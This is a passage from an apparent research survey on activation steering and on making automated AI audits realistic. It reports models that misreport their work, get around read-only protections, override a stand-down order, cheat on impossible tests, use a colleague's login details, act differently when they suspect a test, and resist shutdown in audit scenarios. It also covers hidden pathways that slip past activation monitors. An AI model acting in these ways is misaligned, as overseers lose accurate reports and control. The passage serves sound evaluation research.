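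Neither method extends in an obvious way to evil or sycophantic personas, which have no natural order and show up over whole passages. Wurgaft and colleagues leave sycophancy and refusal to future work. GLP needs no such structure, so it applies to many more traits, but it only makes an activation more typical and can't be used to find a route from one trait to another.

### Whether a prompt can produce a steered state

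When steering makes a model act like a villain, it shows that the later layers can produce a villain's lines from a suitable activation, but there may be no prompt that leads to such an activation.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved that almost surely no prompt exactly reproduces a steered activation. A model with a limited context accepts only finitely many prompts, so prompts can produce only finitely many activations in a continuous space. The squared distance between a steered activation and any one of these is a real-analytic function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with probability zero, and Mishra and colleagues show that this one is not zero everywhere. The result also holds when the steering vector v is a difference of averages. Even if someone chooses v to match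 another prompt's activation at one token, the match almost surely fails at the next token.

An exact match is a very strict standard, though. The theorem covers even a coefficient of one billionth, which would almost never change the model's answer. The practical question is whether some prompt produces a state close enough to cause the same behaviour, and Mishra and colleagues leave closeness to future work.

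They also ran an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations one position at a time, trying every token and keeping the one whose activation matches. On three small models, it recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations but failed at the first token whenever the activations were steered. The steered activations were far from those of every candidate token, though the nearest candidate was usually the original token. This failure is less informative than it sounds, because the first position allows only one activation per vocabulary token, and almost any sizeable shift will miss them all. The algorithm never reached the later positions, which allow many more activations.

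Prompting can also produce a behaviour even when it cannot produce the steered activations. In another of their experiments, prompts with many demonstrations led to behaviour similar to that caused by steering, while the activations moved further from the steered ones.

### What projection leaves unchecked

GLP makes each token's steered activation more plausible, but it models one token at a time, which Luo and colleagues list as a limitation. Suppose each activation were a single number between −1 and 1, and neighbouring tokens in real text always had equal numbers. The pair (1, −1) would never occur, but each number is ordinary by itself, so GLP would have no basis for correcting either. Shi and colleagues' model accounts for the token's position but still generates each token's activation separately.

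A plausible activation can also produce the right answer in the wrong way. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) built hidden pathways into four language models. Each pathway activates only if a signal inside the network rises slightly above its highest value on any of their test prompts, so the models' ordinary answers stay the same. They then edited the activations about 1.4 million times and checked which successful edits depended on a hidden pathway.

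Two standard measures of distance from ordinary activations could not identify the edits that worked through a hidden pathway. On a pronoun task, the measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and they never exceeded 0.62 on any task. A score below 0.5 means these edits tended to be closer to ordinary activations than the other successful edits were. Liu and Chen did not test GLP, which may measure distance better, but they point out that it also examines only the place where the edit happens.

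Their alternative clips every neuron in the later layers to the range it has in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. This score was 0.82 to 1.00 when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual range. It fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. Clipping latent coordinates has the same weakness, because it doesn't correct unusual combinations of values that are each within range.

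These pathways are artificial, so the experiment shows only that the problem is possible. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits relied on neurons outside their usual range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% for one kind of edit on a grammar task, but that edit came from a search designed to avoid the model's main direction for the task.

### Connecting a steered state to an input

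A quick first check is to measure how far ordinary activations extend along the steering direction. If the steered activation lies well beyond the furthest value seen in millions of tokens of real conversation, there is little reason to expect that any prompt would produce it. A value within the range is only weak evidence that such a prompt exists, because the activation may still be unusual in other directions.

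Stronger evidence would be a specific prompt that, without steering, produces activations close to the steered ones over many tokens and several layers. Judging closeness requires a reference distance, such as the typical distance between the activations of two paraphrases. The later layers should also process both sets of activations in the same way, which Liu and Chen's clipping test can partly check.

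The most direct way to confirm a failure found by steering is to reproduce it without steering. An investigator agent or another prompt search can look for prompts that elicit the steered response from the unsteered model. If a realistic prompt elicits the same behaviour, the failure is real, whether or not the activations match. If the search finds no such prompt, it may have missed one.

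## Realistic scenarios in automated audits of language models

Many language models now work as agents, with access to files, email or a command line. Some of their failures appear only after many steps, in a situation that gives the model a reason and an opportunity to misbehave. A search over single prompts will miss these failures, and building such situations by hand is slow, so developers use a second language model to build them.

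To use Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, a researcher writes a seed instruction in ordinary language, for example to find out whether a model will tamper with a shutdown script. An auditor model then invents a scenario and plays every part except the target, which is the model being tested. The auditor writes the system prompt and the user's messages, and makes up tools and the results the target gets when it calls them. It can also roll the conversation back and try something else. Finally, a judge model scores the transcript for deception, sycophancy and other misbehaviour. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and has handed its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit.

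### Two problems with unrealistic scenarios

A scenario invented for an audit may never occur in real use. In one set of audits, the target model worked for a fictional organization and came across evidence of wrongdoing. Some targets tried to report it even when the "wrongdoing" was harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. Reporting it is a mistake, but few real agents will ever face that situation.

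The target may also recognize the test and behave better than it would in real use, so an unrealistic scenario can make a dangerous model look safe. In the image and traffic searches, unrealistic inputs usually had the opposite effect, making a system look worse than it was.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) separates two sources of suspicion. The task can be suspicious, for example if the target has unusual authority or sees secret information, but removing these elements would change what the audit tests. The environment can also reveal the test through inconsistent tool results or obviously planted evidence. To reduce such clues, Anthropic revised the seed instructions and added a filter that makes the auditor rewrite implausible actions. Together, these changes lowered the rate of stated suspicion in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. However, some targets overlooked the subtler opportunities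 to misbehave, so a lower misbehaviour score did not always mean better behaviour.

### The realism win rate

A fluency penalty is little help here, because an invented company's emails can read as smoothly as a real company's. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, compare audits with real transcripts instead. A judge model reads an audit transcript next to a real one and decides which is more realistic. Given N real transcripts, the realism win rate of an audit is

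(number of comparisons in which the judge picks the audit as more realistic) / N.

If audits and real transcripts were indistinguishable, the average would be 50%.

An ideal judge would not simply pick the transcript that is more common in real use. It would compute the ratio

r(x) = p_real(x) / p_audit(x)

for both transcripts and pick the one with the higher value. Suppose that 1% of real conversations and 50% of audits contain a harmful request. The ratio is 0.02 for transcripts with such a request and 1.98 for those without. If this were the only clue, the odds would be 99 to 1 that the harmless transcript is the real one.

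We should therefore expect real conversations with harmful requests to look like tests. When Kissane and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 compare real transcripts with each other, harmful chats from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, consistently had lower win rates than ordinary ones. Maximizing the win rate can thus steer an audit away from rare but real dangers, as a strong likelihood penalty does. A fairer standard for an audit about harmful requests is the win rate of real harmful requests, which may be well below 50%.

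Other measures have their own problems. When Sonnet 4.5 rated single transcripts, it sometimes confidently labelled real coding sessions as tests. Counting how often targets say they are being tested misses unstated suspicion.

### Real prompts, tools and code

Kissane and colleagues tried to make the environment more realistic by giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. In their five scenarios, a user asks the target to fix a bug without changing the tests, but one test is impossible to pass. The average win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, and the judge described far fewer audits as "too clean". Sonnet 4.5's cheating rate did not change significantly, which suggests that the fake environment had not caused the cheating.

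In a scenario where the target could prevent its own shutdown, the win rate stayed near zero even with the same materials. Rewriting the seed instruction raised it to 15.0%, and adding the materials then raised it only to 19.3%. Better user messages are not enough either. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* reports that a prompt-writing tool made the first message more realistic but not the whole transcript.

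### Critique refinement

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, optimize each of the auditor's actions for realism. Their method, critique refinement, has four steps:

1. The auditor drafts its next action, such as a user message or a tool result.
2. A copy of the target model reads the conversation and explains how to make the draft look more like real use.
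3. The auditor revises the draft.
4. Another copy of the target compares the two versions and keeps the one that looks more like real use. The winner can then go through another round.

In the main version, four drafts each go through two rounds of critique and revision, and the four winners then compete in a knockout. One turn of the audit takes 12 drafts and revisions, 8 critiques and 11 comparisons. The table shows win rates over 149 seed instructions, and costs estimated on 50 of them.

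| Target | Win rate before | Win rate after | Cost compared with an ordinary audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 21 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 23 times |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 18 times |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 29 times |

The targets also voiced suspicion less often, though GPT-5.5 had rarely done so before. To check this, one researcher rated 65 transcripts that a judge model had flagged, nearly all without knowing which method had produced them. Stated suspicion was lower after refinement in 31 of 52 matched cases and higher in 4. Even after refinement, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could still pick out the audit more than 90% of the time.

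Most of the gain comes from revising drafts. On Sonnet 4.6, sixteen rounds of revision raised the win rate from 9% to 34%, while picking the best of up to eight independent drafts barely raised it. A critique can identify a specific giveaway that a new draft is likely to repeat.

### Running the target in its real software

A coding agent normally runs inside a harness, the software that supplies its system prompt and tools. In a standard audit, the auditor invents the prompt and tools. Meridian Labs' *Dish* instead runs the target model inside a real harness, such as Claude Code or Codex CLI.

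Ahlqvist and colleagues tested this on 12 coding scenarios and a reworded version of each. The win rate rose from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6, from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5 and from 2% to 3% for Opus 4.8. Only the first two gains were statistically significant. Combining the harness with critique refinement gave the highest win rate for all five targets, including 9% for GPT-5.5. The harness alone did not make the targets voice less suspicion, perhaps because most scenarios were still dramatic, such as one that gave the model a chance to copy itself elsewhere.

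To rule out the effect of dramatic tasks, the researchers gave the auditor the opening message of each of 50 real coding sessions, had it recreate the rest, and compared each recreation with the original. For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, neither method alone reached a win rate of 20%. The simulated environment made most audits recognizable even when the task was ordinary.

### More attempts or more realistic ones

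The auditor could instead use the extra computation to make more attempts. Ahlqvist and colleagues raised the auditor's limit from 30 turns to 235, enough for a typical audit to make five to nine attempts. On all three models tested, the attempt with the worst behaviour scored higher for concerning behaviour than the refined audit, but it was much less realistic.

Choosing the most realistic attempt did not close the gap. For Sonnet 4.6, the chosen attempts had a win rate of 18%, compared with 28% for refinement on the same scenarios. For the other two models, they did hardly better than an ordinary audit. These figures come from comparisons with real transcripts that were not used to choose the attempts. Using the same comparisons for both choosing and scoring gave a figure of 26% for Sonnet, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually too high.

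Later attempts also tended to stray from the seed instruction. When Ahlqvist and colleagues counted only attempts that followed it about as well as the first one did, the worst attempt on Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.36 for concerning behaviour on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.35 for refinement and 0.23 for an ordinary audit. For this model, refinement therefore found about as much misbehaviour as the worst attempt did, and in more realistic scenarios. They recommend more attempts for finding as much misbehaviour as possible, and refinement when auditors worry that a model behaves differently in tests.

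### Changes in purpose and behaviour

Realism often conflicts with the purpose of an audit, since the easiest way to make a scenario look like ordinary work is to remove what it was meant to test. For GPT-5.5, refinement lowered the score for how well the audit followed its seed instruction from 0.88 to 0.73. GPT-5.5's critiques caused the drop. Only about 9% of them mentioned the specific goal of the audit, compared with 49% of Opus 4.8's. In a small test, using Opus 4.8 as the critic restored the score. The gains in realism persisted in scenarios that stayed close to their purpose, so drift from that purpose does not explain them.

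Refinement also changed which misbehaviour appeared. The refined audits were longer and more gradual, with less overt harmful intent. In one ordinary audit, the system prompt described the target as a shopping assistant for an illegal drug market, and Sonnet 4.6 refused nine times. In the refined version, the prompt looked like one for a normal online shop. Sonnet searched for sellers and returned a ranked list, then stopped one turn later. Opus 4.8 more often misreported its work during long tasks. In one case, it told a director that a notice had gone to two people, although it had no email tool and had only written a file.

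GPT-5.5's score for concerning behaviour fell instead. In an ordinary audit set at a power station, it alerted the regulator and later overrode an order to stand down. In the refined version, it raised one authorized alert and left the rest to management. But the refined version had no order to stand down and no breach of the emission limits, so GPT-5.5 did not have to make the same choice. The milder response is weak evidence that the original failure was a search artifact.

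### Letting the tested model judge realism

In critique refinement, copies of the target model criticize the drafts, select among them and compute the final win rate. The search could therefore exploit quirks of that model, much as an image search can exploit the validity checker that guides it. Ahlqvist and colleagues tested for this by having GPT-5.5 judge Opus 4.8's coding audits and vice versa. Refinement and the harness still improved on ordinary audits, although the gains varied in size. This is reassuring, but two language models may share the same mistaken idea of real use. Unlike the studies of image validity, this one did not check the realism verdicts against human judgments.

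The judge's verdicts are also sometimes inconsistent. In 13 of 250 cases, the judge preferred the harness version to the ordinary audit in a direct comparison, but the ordinary audit did better against the real session. This could not happen if the judge gave each transcript a fixed ratio r(x). Differences of a few percentage points in win rate therefore deserve little weight.

A model that wanted to appear safe could also use its role as critic to steer the auditor away from the real test or leave a clue in place. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign of this, but they did not investigate it, and they expect such collusion to be discoverable in current models. The drift with GPT-5.5 shows that a critic can weaken a test without any intention to do so. A different model would be a safer critic, but it might miss clues that the target notices.

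### Continuing real sessions

Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, start from real data, as STRIVE did with recorded traffic. They took 100 public coding sessions, cut each at a natural point, and let an auditor continue it for up to three exchanges. They ran 900 audits across three models and three situations.

In a sample of 90, the audits had a win rate of 42%, compared with 43% for the real sessions they continued and 29% for scenarios the auditor built from scratch. A third of the comparison transcripts contained known misbehaviour, so misbehaviour alone did not mark a transcript as a test. Only five of the 900 audits contained any suspicion, however uncertain, that they were tests, compared with one in 100 real sessions.

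This is the best result for realism among these methods, but it is partly a product of the setup, because the judge compares whole transcripts and each audit begins with real text. The choice of session explained 92% of the variation in the audits' win rates. The judge was also a small model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, so the figures are not comparable with those of Ahlqvist and colleagues.

The failures were ordinary. When a file they needed to edit was read-only, the three target models got around the protection in 87% to 94% of audits. Without further instructions, this could be a reasonable fix for a wrong setting, so Lim and Neo added an explicit rule against editing protected files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro then stopped completely, but Kimi K3 still got around the protection in 13 of 100 audits, which are much clearer failures than the original ones.

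Other rates are harder to interpret. The models used a colleague's login details in only 1% to 6% of audits, but some never ran a command that would have revealed those details. All the sessions also came from Claude Code, and none of the tested models was a Claude model, so a tested model might have detected that it had not written the earlier replies.

### How the auditor's information changes the result

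*Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) tests how the background material given to auditors affects how much misbehaviour they find. When Grok 4.5 audited itself, giving it a real codebase lowered the average score for cheating on impossible coding tasks from 4.8 to 1.3, on a scale from 1 to 10. When it audited DeepSeek V4 Flash, the average fell from 3.9 to 1.8. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the auditor, scores were close to the minimum with or without the codebase.

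If targets behave better when they suspect a test, a more realistic environment should have raised these scores. Slater and colleagues suggest two explanations for the fall. The codebase may have restricted the auditor to a scenario less suited to provoking cheating, or the targets may treat workarounds as more acceptable in toy problems. Only the second would mean that the unrealistic setting caused some of the original cheating. Changing only the surrounding code, while keeping the user's messages and the impossible task fixed, could help separate the two.

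Giving the auditor records of how the target had behaved on a related benchmark, by contrast, raised the cheating score for all four pairs of auditor and target, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. The abstract of the benchmark's paper alone produced most of this rise. The effect disappeared when Slater and colleagues used the seed instructions from Kissane and colleagues' study. The average score from such an audit therefore depends heavily on the information the auditor receives, and cannot be used to estimate how often a model cheats in real use.
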